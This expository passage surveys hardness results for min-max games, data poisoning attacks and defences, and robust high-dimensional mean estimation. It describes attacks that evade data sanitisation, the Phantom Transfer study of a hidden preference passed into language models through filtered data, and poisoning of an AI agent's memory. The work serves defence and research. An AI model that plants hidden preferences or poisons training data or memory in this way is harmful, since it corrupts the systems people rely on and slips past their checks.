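*Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2024) shows how a constraint that keeps the two players close together makes the game hard. The proof starts from a problem about a steady wind in a box, where a linear function F(x) gives the wind at each point x. The task is to find a point where a leaf would come to rest, either because the air is still or because the wind presses it against a wall. Such a point always exists, but in many dimensions it is PPAD-hard to find. In the game with f(x, y) = (x − y)·F(x), almost the same wind pushes both players as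 long as they stay close together. A local equilibrium therefore gives a resting place for the leaf, so finding the equilibrium is at least as hard as finding the resting place.

The joint constraint is what makes this game hard. This f is only quadratic in x and linear in y, and with separate constraints, a game that is concave in the attacker's choices is fairly easy, because the number of steps grows only as a fixed power of 1/ε and of the number of variables.

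In February 2026, Bernasconi and Castiglioni proved PPAD-hardness even when each player can set their d variables freely between 0 and 1. The result still holds if ε shrinks only like a fixed power of 1/d.

### How the 2026 proof works

Hardness proofs for games that aren't zero-sum often make one player imitate the other. This doesn't work in a zero-sum game, because if one player gains by staying close to the other, the other gains by moving away. Bernasconi and Castiglioni instead let the players' strategies differ and use the gap between them to encode information.

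The hardness proof starts with a circuit whose wires run in loops. Each wire carries 0, 1 or an undefined value. One type of gate outputs 1 if both its inputs are 0, and 0 if either input is 1. The other type copies a 0 or a 1 onto two wires, and when its input is undefined, it must still put a 0 or 1 on at least one of them. A consistent set of values always exists, but because of the loops, you can't find it by computing from one end of the circuit to the other, and finding such a set is PPAD-complete.

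Each player controls a block of variables for every wire. A large gap between the two blocks means the wire carries 1, and a small gap means it carries 0. At a local equilibrium, these values must be consistent with the gates.

If the gate should output 0, the remaining terms of f reward one player for increasing the distance between them and the other for reducing it. Both players therefore move in the same direction until they reach the same boundary. The gap between them is then zero, and the wire correctly carries 0.

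If the gate should output 1, the construction switches on a copy of the wind problem for that wire. The players can then stay together only where the leaf would come to rest. Anywhere else, they must be apart in a local equilibrium, and the wire carries 1. No term suited to the construction can always separate the players, because a fixed-point argument shows that each such term has some point where they can stay together. Bernasconi and Castiglioni therefore make finding such a point PPAD-hard.

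Each gap also influences later gates, which complicates the argument by giving the players another reason to change the gap. The strength Δ of this side effect isn't known in advance, so the construction contains n copies of each block and adds a term M_i × (gap)² to copy i. The numbers M_i are spread evenly over a range from negative to positive that grows in proportion to n, while Δ grows only like log n. With enough copies, M_i nearly cancels Δ in some of them, and the argument works in those copies.

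Every local equilibrium therefore gives either a consistent set of values for the circuit or a point where the leaf comes to rest. Either one lets us quickly compute a solution to the end-of-the-line problem.

### Simpler games that are still hard

PPAD-hardness rules out fast algorithms only if PPAD problems are really hard, and the February proof did not exclude a method that needs few queries but a lot of computation between them. In May, *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) proved a stronger limit for algorithms that learn about f only through its values and slopes. When the players have separate boxes, such an algorithm can need a number of queries exponential in d, even with unlimited computing time between queries. The proof relies on no unproven assumption. Gradient methods learn about f in this way, so no variant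 of them can be fast on every game.

The same hardness holds for much simpler functions than those in the February proof, which encode a circuit and might never come up in practice. In June, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026) showed this in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials*, using quadratic polynomials in which no variable is squared and each appears in at most three terms. The circling example, xy, is a one-term polynomial of this kind. The hard ones also contain products of two variables that belong to the same player, which break convexity. For instance, x₁x₂ is 0 at (1, 0) and at (0, 1), but 0.25 halfway between them.

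Such products arise naturally when several people play on one side. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2026), a parallel paper from the same month, studies teams whose members share a payoff but randomise independently, so the chance of a joint move is the product of the members' probabilities. Finding a Nash equilibrium is easy for one player against one, but PPAD-complete for two against two. The two sides' interests are exactly opposed in both games, but the bigger game is hard because teammates cannot coordinate.

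A game in which each player chooses just one number is easier, because an algorithm can search a grid over the square of possible choices, but it is still hard when the answer needs many correct digits. *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues, October 2026) proves that any deterministic algorithm that sees only the values and slopes of f needs on the order of 1/√ε queries in the worst case. Two more correct digits therefore take about ten times as many queries, whereas in a convex-concave game extra digits take few additional queries. For algorithms that can inspect the formula of f, the paper proves CLS-hardness. CLS is a subclass of PPAD that contains high-precision versions of plain minimisation, so this is weaker evidence of difficulty than PPAD-hardness.

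### Poisoning has one problem inside another

The min-max formula fits evasion. A poisoner moves before the defender trains, and cares about the model's errors on future data instead of its fit to the training set. If C is the clean data, P the planted records and V the damage that the attacker is after, he has to solve

max over P of V(θ(P)), where θ(P) minimises the training loss on C and P together.

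This is a two-level optimisation problem. In the example of the ten readings, the inner problem can be solved with a formula. The mean minimises the sum of squared distances, so a planted reading of z gives a mean of (90 + z)/10, and the attacker can see that he should make z as large as he can. A neural network has no such formula, so the attacker has to retrain the model to find out exactly what a set of planted records does. If the defender first chooses the training procedure, as in the game of Barreno and colleagues, the problem has a third level.

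Two-level problems can be NP-hard even when every formula in them is linear. Suppose a leader picks numbers x_i between 0 and 1 that satisfy some linear inequalities. A follower then makes each y_i as large as possible, subject to y_i ≤ x_i and y_i ≤ 1 − x_i, so y_i becomes the smaller of x_i and 1 − x_i. The leader wants to minimize the sum of the y_i, which is zero exactly when every x_i is 0 or 1. The leader can therefore reach zero only if the inequalities have a solution in zeros and ones, and deciding whether they do is NP-hard. School timetabling can be written in this form, with x_i = 1 if a particular class meets in a given room at a given hour.

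This small game is also zero-sum. Neither player randomises, and the leader's choice limits the follower's options, which together are enough to make a linear problem NP-hard. Not every poisoning problem is hard, as the mean shows, but a general method for two-level problems would have to handle cases like this one.

In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) prove that finding an evasion attack on a ReLU classifier, a network built from units like the max(0, au) above, is NP-hard. They also prove that training such a classifier to be robust is harder still, one level up the polynomial hierarchy. An attacker needs a small change to the input that alters the label, and anybody can check a proposed change by running the network once. The defender needs parameters for which no small change alters the label. Robust training is harder because checking proposed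 parameters requires ruling out every attack, which is already a hard problem.

The asymmetry favours the attacker, but it concerns exact solutions. A real attacker needs only one change that works and can often find it without solving the general problem.

### Does the worst case matter?

These theorems all imply that any fast method must fail on some games. But spam filters aren't trained on losses that encode circuits with loops, and the games that arise in practice may be much easier than the worst case. Table games with random payoffs are an encouraging example, because they are usually easier to solve than the hardest table games.

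The results on quadratic polynomials weaken this objection somewhat, because they show that a game can be hard to solve even when its functions are simple. But the coefficients in those polynomials still come from a carefully designed circuit, and no theorem here gives a probability that a network trained on real data will produce anything similar.

Adversarial training and related methods are notoriously unstable, and Bernasconi and Castiglioni propose computational hardness as the more fundamental reason. It may be, but plain gradient steps also fail on the game xy, which is about as easy as a game can be, so instability in practice doesn't establish hardness. It would be better evidence if it persisted after averaging, extragradient steps and similar repairs, but even then it would only count against the methods people had tried.

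Some properties of f make the problem easy again. One is concavity in the attacker's choices, and others are weaker conditions which ensure that the players' gradient steps point towards a solution overall. A defender who can show that her loss has such a property need not worry about the worst case. This is difficult to show for a large network, so she cannot count on a fast exact method, but she also cannot conclude that her problem is intractable.

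### What a local equilibrium is worth

Suppose the defender finds a local equilibrium. She then knows that small changes to the attack will not raise the loss by more than ε, and that small changes to her parameters would not help noticeably against the attack y*. She doesn't know whether a very different attack would succeed, or whether a very different network would do better.

In the matching game, x = y = 0.5 and x = y = 0.1 are both local equilibria with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.07, and the loss at both is 0. But an attacker who is free to move anywhere can raise the loss to 0.25 at x = 0.5 and to 0.81 at x = 0.1. The equilibrium condition therefore does not distinguish the defender's best commitment from a bad one. At both points the attack is the least harmful one available, and it still satisfies the condition because the slope of the loss is zero at a minimum as well as at a maximum.

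Checking a proposed local equilibrium is also hard. Bernasconi and colleagues noted in 2024 that verifying an arbitrary candidate is co-NP-hard in general, which means it is roughly as hard as proving that no workable timetable exists.

If every permitted attack lies within δ of y*, the local condition guarantees that none of them can push the loss on the training examples above f(x*, y*) + ε. But δ must be less than √(2ε/L), and within that distance f differs from a straight line by less than ε. The defender could therefore estimate the worst attack from the slope alone, much as she can with a linear classifier.

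## What can attackers and defenders do when the exact game is out of reach?

The hardness of two-level problems is mostly a problem for the defender. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes did not involve solving a game. A better word list would have done more harm, but an attacker who only wants the user to switch the filter off doesn't need the best list, and the hardness theorems don't stop him from finding one that is good enough. The defender wants to withstand every attack, including those nobody has tried yet, and to be sure of that she has to know how much harm the worst one can do.

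### How an attacker enlarges a small weakness

Limits on attackers' computing time protect cryptographic systems, but Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) prove in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* that they often can't protect a learner from poisoning. Suppose a deterministic learning procedure trains on m independently drawn examples. Some bad outcome, such as a wrong label for one particular message, has a fixed positive probability even without an attacker, because some samples are unlucky. An attacker can then raise that probability to nearly 1 by replacing on the order of √m examples. He needs only polynomial time, he can do it while the examples are still arriving, and every replacement has its correct label. He has to be able to run the learning procedure and check the outcome, but he doesn't need to know how the procedure works.

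Coin flips show where the square root comes from. In 10,000 fair flips, the number of heads typically differs from 5,000 by about 50. Suppose the learner fails whenever there are more than 5,000 heads, which happens about half the time. If an attacker turns 100 tails into heads, changing 1% of the data, the learner fails unless the original flips gave 4,900 heads or fewer, which has only about a 2% chance. With a million flips, the attacker would need about 1,000 changes for the same effect, or 0.1% of the data.

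A real learner does more than count heads, so the attacker has to work out which replacements make the bad outcome more likely. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) proved that suitable replacements exist, but finding them could take exponential time. After Mahloujifar and Mahmoody found a fast method, *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) extended it to outcomes that are much rarer before the attack, as long as their initial probability is at least one over some fixed power of the amount of data.

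This is consistent with robust statistics. In the coin example, the attacker changes 1% of the flips and moves the share of heads by one percentage point, a small shift of the kind a robust estimate allows. The learner fails because its decision depends on which side of 50% the share falls. If it failed only above 60%, it would almost never fail on untouched data, and changing 100 flips would make no practical difference. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody likewise say that the attack in their theorem amplifies an existing weakness.

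### When limits on the attacker do help

*Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) constructs a task where the attacker's limited computing time protects the defender. Each input comes with a short digital signature and a key for verifying it, and the classifier refuses to label any input whose signature is wrong. An attacker who changes the input has to forge a new signature. With unlimited time he could try every possible signature, but under standard cryptographic assumptions no fast method succeeds. To prevent him from substituting his own key, the construction stores the key in an error-correcting code, so that replacing it would take more changes than the rules allow.

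The result concerns evasion, not poisoning, and requires someone to sign the inputs before the attacker gets to them. Garg and colleagues leave open whether computational limits can help with natural tasks such as recognising images.

Limiting what the attacker sees can also help. *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (2025) compares an attacker who must fix his contamination in advance with one who sees the sample before choosing it. Even when both can only add points, some families of distributions are learnable against the first attacker but not the second. This difference doesn't depend on computing time. But a defender who uses it relies on keeping her data secret, which goes against Kerckhoffs' principle.

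### One calculation that yields both an attack and a bound

A defender who can't find the exact worst attack may still be able to put a ceiling on the damage. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, by Jacob Steinhardt, Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang, does this for a defender who discards outliers by a fixed rule and then trains a classifier with a convex loss on the rest. There are n clean points, and the attacker adds εn more. (Here ε counts planted points per clean point, so adding 30% gives a contamination share of about 23%.)

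To avoid the two-level problem, Steinhardt and his co-authors replace the attacker's goal with the training loss on clean and planted points together. Since no loss is negative, this total is at least as large as the loss on the clean points alone, and with enough data that is close to the loss on future data. Both players now care about the same quantity, so the game is zero-sum. For any given model θ, the attacker can do no better than to put all his points at the one permitted point where the loss is highest, which gives

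U(θ) = (average loss of θ on the clean data) + ε × (highest loss of θ on any permitted point).

This function is convex in θ, however odd the set of permitted points is, so the defender can minimise it quickly if she has a fast way to find the worst point. Its lowest value is the ceiling. The procedure alternates between two steps:

1. Find the permitted point on which the current model does worst, and save it.
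2. Adjust the model a little to reduce U.

After εn rounds, the saved points form an attack. By the same regret argument used for payoff tables, the total loss under this attack gets close to the ceiling as the number of rounds grows.

A small example shows how the ceiling can be too high. Suppose all the clean readings are 10, the defender keeps anything between 8 and 12, ε is 0.1, and the loss is the squared distance from her estimate. The lowest value of U is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, at an estimate of 10. An attacker can reach this total by putting half his points at 8 and half at 12, but the estimate stays at 10, so he does no harm. The most harmful attack puts every point at 12, which moves the estimate to 10.18 and raises the loss on the clean readings to 0.033. The ceiling of 0.4 is valid, but it is about 12 times that loss because it also counts the loss on the planted points. It is tight only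 if the trained model fits those points well.

The models fit two image datasets well. In MNIST-1-7 the task was to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, and in Dogfish it was to tell dogs from fish. The third dataset in the table, IMDB, contains film reviews to be classified as positive or negative. The rule discarded points far from the centre of their class, with thresholds strict enough to remove about 30% of the clean data.

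| Dataset | Centres used by the rule | Planted points added | Error without poison | Error under the strongest attack tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | true | 30% | about 1% | at most 4% (ceiling 7%) |
| Dogfish | true | 30% | about 1% | at most 4% (ceiling 10%) |
| IMDB | true | 3% | 12% | 23% |
| MNIST-1-7 | estimated from poisoned data | 30% | 1% | 40% |
| Dogfish | estimated from poisoned data | 30% | 1% | 22% |

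No real defender knows the true centres. When she estimates them from her data, the planted points shift the centres and therefore the rule, and the error on MNIST-1-7 rises to 40%, though the image datasets were still safe with up to 5% planted points added. The reviews were vulnerable even with the true centres. They contain almost 90,000 different words, most of them irrelevant to whether the reviewer liked the film, so the attacker has many options inside the permitted set.

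The ceiling is only an approximate certificate. It depends on training and future losses being close, and on the removal of outliers hardly affecting the clean data. On the text datasets it was far above the damage from the strongest attack found, so the true worst case could be anywhere in between. The defender needs clean data to compute it, so it is a tool for comparing defences at the design stage. It doesn't cover neural networks, because without a convex loss the attacker might steer training into a bad local minimum.

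### Planted points that look ordinary

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang then designed attacks to get past the outlier rules used in practice, in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018). These rules flag a point if it lies far from its class centre, far from its nearest neighbours or outside the main directions of variation, or if the model fits it badly. Attacks designed without these rules in mind failed against them. The new attacks took the rules into account and placed the planted points near one another. With 3% poisoned data, they raised the error from 3% to 24% on the Enron emails and from 12% to 29% on IMDB.

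A group of similar planted points can get past rules meant to filter out poisoned data. A rule that checks for close neighbours accepts them because they are each other's neighbours. A rule that checks how well the model fits a point accepts them because enough similar points pull the model towards themselves. Each rule examines points one at a time, or uses a standard that the planted points have helped to set, but the damage comes from all of them pulling the model in the same direction. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) also attributes the failure to the assumption that poisoned points lie far from clean ones.

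A robust procedure comes with a proof that any planted points it leaves in can't move the result far. The filter, for instance, tests for the joint effect of many points on the variance. Throwing out odd-looking points also removes data, but without such a proof it isn't robust statistics, because it has only been shown to stop the attacks that somebody tried.

These were small linear classifiers on old datasets. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report a similar but more extreme result for language models in *Phantom Transfer*. They had a model with a hidden preference, for example for the United Kingdom, write short answers. They removed every answer that visibly expressed the preference and fine-tuned models on the ordinary-looking answers that remained. The trained models still picked up the preference. None of the 11 defences applied to the data reliably stopped this, including filtering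 with exact knowledge of the attack and having another model paraphrase every answer. Audits of the trained models sometimes revealed the problem.

SPECTRE, one of the 11 defences, uses robust estimates. But in the main experiments all the training examples came from the biased model, so there was no clean majority for a robust method to recover. These experiments provide strong evidence against inspecting data for suspicious content, but little evidence about attackers who control a small share of the data.

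### Solving a smaller game

Some defenders simplify the game until they can solve it. Dalvi and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, computed how a spammer with known costs would best disguise his messages from an ordinary filter, and then built a filter on the assumption that spam would be disguised this way. Nelson criticised this filter for letting undisguised spam through. The method computes only one best response for each side, so a spammer who learns about the new filter can respond again.

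Michael Brückner and Tobias Scheffer looked for an equilibrium instead. In their *prediction games*, the defender chooses a model's parameters and the attacker chooses how to change future data, with a cost function that penalises larger changes. With Christian Kanzow, they gave conditions in 2012 under which such a game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, so the defender doesn't have to guess which one the attacker will play. In a 2011 version, the defender commits first. In both versions, the defender must know the attacker's cost function. The proof of a single equilibrium also requires loss and cost functions with suitable curvature, which deep networks do not generally provide.

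For poisoning, the simplest thing to randomise is the outlier threshold. If it is fixed, the attacker puts his points just inside it. Each time the defender tightens it, he moves his points further in and she loses more genuine data. In Ou and Samavi's *Mixed Strategy Game Model Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019), she instead draws the threshold at random from a short list. The attacker can do more damage with a more distant point, but only a point inside the tightest threshold is certain to survive. In equilibrium, damage multiplied by the chance of survival is the same at every threshold on the list, much as the guard's odds made both buildings equally attractive to the thief.

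Ou and Samavi tried this on Spambase, a dataset of 4,601 emails, with an attacker who controlled 20% of the training data. With two thresholds, the solution was to remove the outermost 5.8% of points with probability 51.2%, and the outermost 15.7% otherwise. In their model, a point that survives only the looser threshold therefore does almost twice as much damage as one that survives both. The classifier's accuracy under attack was 85.6% with two thresholds and 86.1% with three, which was better than with any fixed threshold they tried. Using more than three didn't help noticeably.

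I would not read much into half a percentage point on one dataset with no margin of error. The model's assumptions matter more, because the defence requires that the attacker cannot see which threshold the defender draws, and that the defender knows roughly how many points were planted and how much damage one does at each distance. The model also adds up the damage point by point, although the attacks of Koh and colleagues work because the points act together. *Interactive Trimming against Evasive Online Data Manipulation Attacks* (2024) treats data that arrives over time as a similar zero-sum game, but it needs a measure of data quality that both sides recognise.

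Researchers have since applied such games to newer systems, usually by giving each player very few choices. In *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2026), vehicles train a shared model, the attacker decides whether to attack, and the defender decides whether to defend. Suppose an attack is worth 10 without a defence and 4 with one, and defending costs 5. If attacking costs 3, the attacker attacks and the defender defends. If it costs 12, neither acts. If it costs 5, no pair of fixed choices is stable, so both have to randomise. The game is simple enough to solve by hand, but someone must first estimate the four numbers.

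*MEMSAD* (2026) studies attackers who plant false entries in the memory that an AI agent consults. The defender commits to a detection threshold and the attacker responds. The paper proves that this game has an equilibrium. It also reports that a combination of detectors reduced the success of three attacks to zero, and describes this as the defender's ideal equilibrium, in which even the attacker's best response gains nothing. Stopping three attacks doesn't establish that, because the best response might be an attack that wasn't tested, as it was for the outlier rules of 2018.

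*Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (2026) proposes using security games to decide which human ratings to audit before a language model trains on them. This looks more promising to me, since an auditor with limited time resembles a guard with several buildings to watch. But it is still a proposal, and the auditor would need to know how much harm false ratings can do, alone and in combination.

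### Preparing for the worst distribution

Distributionally robust optimisation makes no attempt to describe the attacker's aims. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, define it as the search for decisions that do best under the worst distribution in an *ambiguity set*, a family of distributions that fit what the defender knows. The set often contains every distribution within some distance δ of the training data, so she solves

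min over θ of max over Q within δ of the data of (expected loss of θ under Q).

With distributionally robust optimisation, the defender only has to assume how far the distribution can move. Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, point out that this method protects against changes that come after she has trained her model, whereas robust statistics tries to undo contamination that happened before training.

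The ten readings show how large the difference can be. Nine are near 10 and one was planted at 1,000, which gives a mean of 109. Suppose the ambiguity set allows any reweighting that at most doubles the weight of each reading, and the loss is the squared error. The worst reweighting doubles the weight of the 1,000, and the best estimate against it is about 208. That estimate is sensible if such readings may become more common, but if an attacker invented the reading, the method has doubled the attacker's influence.

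A robust statistician asks instead what clean data the readings could have come from. If she may discard one reading, she chooses the discard and the estimate that together minimise the squared error, so she drops the 1,000 and estimates 10. Blanchet and colleagues call this approach optimistic, because it minimises over the possible distributions as well as over the estimate. The usual ambiguity sets are pessimistic, but others exist. *Holistic Robust Data-Driven Decisions* (2022) designs sets that do allow for corrupted training data.

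A defender discarding one of ten readings can try all ten choices, but if she is discarding ten of 100 records, there are far too many possible sets to try, so she needs another way to limit the damage.

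## How can a poisoned average be repaired without predicting the attack?

A defender who averages single numbers can take the median instead of searching through every set of records she might discard. The median moved by only 0.05 when an attacker added a reading of 1,000. But a record in a modern dataset is usually a list of many numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. The length of the list, d, is the *dimension* of the data.

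Suppose each record contains d = 1,000 numbers, and the numbers in clean records are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The true mean is then a list of 1,000 zeros. An attacker controls a tenth of the data (a contamination share of ε = 0.1) and sets every number in his records to 1.

### Small errors in a thousand coordinates

The simplest extension of the median takes the median of each coordinate separately. In each coordinate, 90% of the values come from the normal distribution and 10% equal 1, which moves the median to about 0.14. This error is small, but it occurs in all 1,000 coordinates. The distance between the estimate and the true mean is the square root of the sum of the squared errors, which is 0.14 × √1,000, or about 4.4. The ordinary mean moves by 0.1 in each coordinate and 3.16 overall, so the median does worse against this attack.

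*Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) explains that the coordinate-wise median can have an error of order ε√d. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the records, has the same weakness, and in the example it is off by about 3.5. If the error is ε√d, keeping it to 0.1 requires a contamination share ε of at most about 0.3% when the number of dimensions d is 1,000, and 0.03% when d is 100,000.

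Throwing out records that lie far from the rest doesn't help either. The squared length of a clean record is a sum of 1,000 squares that average 1, so the record's length is almost always between 29 and 34. The attacker's records have a length of √1,000, or about 31.6, which is typical. Their individual values are ordinary too, since about a third of clean values are more than 1 away from 0.

The attacker's records are identical in this example, so a check for duplicates would find them. But he could make each number 0.5 plus random noise with a variance of 0.75. His records would still have a length of about 31.6, no two would be alike, and the mean would still move by 1.58.

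### An accurate median that nobody could compute

The statistician John Tukey proposed a better extension of the median. A flat cut through a point divides the data in two. The *depth* of the point is the smallest share of the records that any such cut leaves on one side, and the *Tukey median* is the deepest point. In one dimension, this is the ordinary median. In the example, it lies within about 0.3 of the true mean, because depth depends on every direction, including the diagonal along which all the planted records lie far out.

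For normal data, the Tukey median has error of order ε in any number of dimensions, and no method can do better. But it is NP-hard to compute in general. Diakonikolas and Kane describe a direct way to get the same accuracy by taking a one-dimensional median in each of a fine grid of directions and combining the results. The number of directions grows exponentially with d, and even 2^d would be about 10^301 in the example.

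Other classical robust estimators have the same problem. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) quotes Peter Huber's 1997 complaint that then-recent techniques for tolerating large shares of bad data seemed unusable even for a regression with 2,000 rows and 50 columns. As far as anyone knew, then, using robust statistics to avoid intractable games meant solving another intractable problem.

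Two groups independently changed this in 2016. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, gave the first fast methods whose error does not depend on the dimension d. Lai, Rao and Vempala, in *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance*, gave a fast method whose error grows only like √log d.

Computing the Tukey median of an arbitrary set of points is still NP-hard, but the new methods only have to work when most of the points come from a well-behaved distribution. In that case the Tukey median is close to the true mean, so any other accurate estimate of the mean is also close to the Tukey median.

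### What a shifted mean does to the variance

The defender does not need to find every planted record. Records scattered in random directions can stay, because their effects on the mean largely cancel out. Planted records do harm only if they pull the mean in the same direction, which also affects the variance.

The *covariance matrix* is a table with d rows and d columns. The entry in row j and column k is the average product of the deviations from the mean in coordinates j and k. In the example, the diagonal entries, which are the variances of single coordinates, are 0.99 and would be 1 for clean data. All the others are 0.09 and would be 0. No single entry looks alarming, but the variance along the direction (1, 1, …, 1) combines all the entries. It is 0.99 + 999 × 0.09, or about 91, and would be 1 for clean data.

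The direction with the largest variance is the *top eigenvector* of the covariance matrix. A computer can find it quickly by starting with a random direction and repeatedly multiplying it by the matrix.

The same thing happens with any attack that moves the mean far. Let g be the distance between the mean of the clean records and the mean of the bad ones. Along the line that joins the two means,

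variance = (1 − ε) × (variance of clean records) + ε × (variance of bad records) + ε(1 − ε)g².

The bad records shift the overall mean by εg. If this shift is s, then g is s/ε and the last term is (1 − ε)s²/ε, which is about 90 for s = 3.16 and ε = 0.1. The attacker can't offset this term by rearranging his records, because their own variance is never negative. A harmful shift of the mean therefore increases the variance in at least one direction.

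The defender can reverse this reasoning and use the variance to bound the shift in the mean. If she finds that the variance is at most 2 in every direction, then in the example 0.9 + 0.09g² is at most 2. A cluster of bad records can therefore sit no more than about 3.5 from the clean mean and shift the overall mean by no more than about 0.35. This bound does not depend on the dimension.

### What the clean data have to be like

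The calculation assumes that the clean records have a variance of 1 along every line, but the strong adversary can lower that variance by deleting clean records. If he deletes the 10% of normally distributed values furthest from 0, the variance of the rest falls to 0.62, so he can plant more bad records without exceeding the limit of 2.

*Stability* limits how much he can gain this way. Diakonikolas and Kane call a set of clean records (ε, δ)-stable if the following holds for every direction v, whichever records the attacker removes, up to a share ε. Write μ for the true mean and v·(x − μ) for the distance of record x from μ along v. For the records that remain,

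the average of v·(x − μ) is between −δ and δ, and

the average of (v·(x − μ))² is between 1 − δ²/ε and 1 + δ²/ε.

A large sample of normal data is stable with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.2. Removing the highest tenth of the values in one direction moves the mean by 0.195, and removing the most extreme tenth lowers the average square by 0.38, just inside the limit of 0.4. An attacker who replaces a tenth of the records while keeping the variance below 2 in every direction can therefore shift the mean by at most about 0.6. In general, if the largest variance in any direction is 1 + λ, the error is at most of order δ + √(ελ).

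Every robust method needs an assumption about the clean data, and stability is a precise form of that assumption. The earlier readings, with 99% near 10 and 1% at a million, are not stable because removing that 1% moves the mean by 10,000.

The defender can't check stability directly because she never sees the clean records on their own, so she has to know something about the distribution they come from. She also needs enough of them. With only 1,000 clean normal records in 1,000 dimensions, the variance in some direction will be near 4 by chance alone. For normal data, d/ε² records are enough, up to a constant factor. In the example, d/ε² is 100,000.

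### The filter

When the variance is too large in some direction, the defender has to remove records. In 2016 Diakonikolas and his co-authors gave two ways to do this. One uses convex programming and is slow in practice. The other is the *filter*. Diakonikolas and Kane's version works as follows.

1. Compute the mean of the records.
2. Compute their covariance matrix.
3. Find its top eigenvector v and the variance along v.
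4. If this variance is below a chosen threshold, return the mean and stop.
5. Otherwise, give each record x a score, (v·(x − mean))², the square of its distance from the mean along v.
6. Keep the scores of the highest-scoring records, up to a share ε of the data, and set all other scores to 0.
7. Remove each record with a probability equal to its score divided by the highest score, and go back to step 1.

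To carry out step 7, the defender can draw a random number between 0 and the highest score and remove every record that scores at least that number. The attacker may know this rule, but he has to plant his records before the defender draws the number.

In the example with 100,000 records, the top eigenvector is the diagonal. Every planted record scores 810, while the clean records score 11 on average and about 56 at most. Any cut-off between 56 and 810 removes all the planted records and no others, and a random cut-off falls in this range about 93% of the time. The mean of the remaining 90,000 records is off by about 0.1, the usual sampling error for that many clean records in 1,000 dimensions. If the attacker splits his records into clusters in different directions, one round may remove only some of them, and later rounds remove others.

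A defender who knows that the clean data are normally distributed can choose the cut-off without a random draw. Fewer than one in a million clean values lie more than 5 standard deviations from the mean. If 1% of the records lie that far out, almost all of them are planted, and removing them discards hardly any clean data.

Lai and colleagues use the link between mean and variance differently. They first discard the most extreme records or give them less weight, then take the ordinary mean in the half of the directions with the smallest variance. The mean is reliable there because the remaining planted records have limited lengths and cannot inflate the variance in every direction at once. They then project the data onto the other half and repeat. Ten halvings reduce 1,000 dimensions to one, where the median works. Their program processed 5,000 records in 500 dimensions in a couple of seconds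 on a laptop.

### Why the filter removes more bad records than good ones

The gap between the scores is not always so wide. Suppose the planted cluster is only 3.8 from the clean mean, which gives a variance of 2.2 and narrowly fails the test. Each planted record then scores 11.7, and together they have 53% of the total score. The clean records have the other 47% because there are nine times as many of them. A filter that removed records in proportion to score would lose almost as many clean records as planted ones. Step 6 prevents this, because about 99% of the records in the top tenth by score are planted.

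The average score of all the records is the variance along v, which is 1 + λ. Because the clean records are stable, their average score is only a little more than 1, even though the filter measures them from a shifted mean. The bad records must therefore account for most of the excess λ.

The top-scoring group contains at least as many records as there are bad ones, so its total score is at least that of the bad records. The clean records in the group make up at most a share ε of the data. Under stability, removing any such set barely changes the average square of the clean records, so the set can contribute only a little of the group's score. When λ is at least 8δ²/ε, and ε and δ are small enough, the bad records account for at least half of the group's score.

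Each round therefore removes, on average, at least as many bad records as clean ones. Since there are only εn bad records, the filter removes at most about εn clean ones on average over the whole run. A single run can remove more, but Diakonikolas and Kane prove that, with probability at least 2/3, the attacker and the filter together never remove more than a share 6ε of the clean records. The remaining clean records are still stable, so when the data pass the variance test, their mean is close to the true one.

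The filter always removes the record with the highest score, so it must stop eventually. On poisoned real datasets, it typically needed only a few rounds.

Six times 10% is 60%, so this version of the proof doesn't cover the example, even though the filter works on it. Its constants suit contamination shares of a few per cent. Later proofs extend the guarantee to every share below one half.

### How accurate the repaired mean is

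The accuracy depends on what the defender can assume about the clean data. The table omits constant factors, and "fourth moment" means the average fourth power of the distance from the mean.

| Assumption about the clean data, in every direction | Order of the error | With ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance at most 1 | √ε | 0.1 |
| Variance 1 and a limited fourth moment | ε^(3/4) | 0.032 |
| Variance 1 and tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution | ε√log(1/ε) | 0.021 |

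Under each of these assumptions, no method can improve on the error by more than a constant factor. In the first case, 1% of the clean records might lie at a distance of 10 and all the others at 0. The variance is then about 1, and the distant records contribute 0.1 to the mean. An attacker can delete them, and the defender cannot know that they existed.

If the clean data are exactly normal with a known covariance, the filter's error is still of order ε√log(1/ε). An error of only order ε is unavoidable, because two normal distributions whose means are about ε apart overlap so much that the attacker can add points to each and make the two mixtures identical. More data doesn't help, since even an infinite sample looks the same in both cases.

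A more elaborate filter achieves error of order ε when the attacker can only add records. There is evidence that no fast method can do as well against the strong adversary, but at ε = 0.01 the difference in error is only a factor of about two.

The constant factors can matter more than this. For clean data with a variance of at most 1, the filter in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* stops once the largest variance is at most 9. In the example, a cluster at a distance of 9.5 could then shift the mean by 0.95, about three times √ε.

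### Why a non-convex problem turns out to be easy

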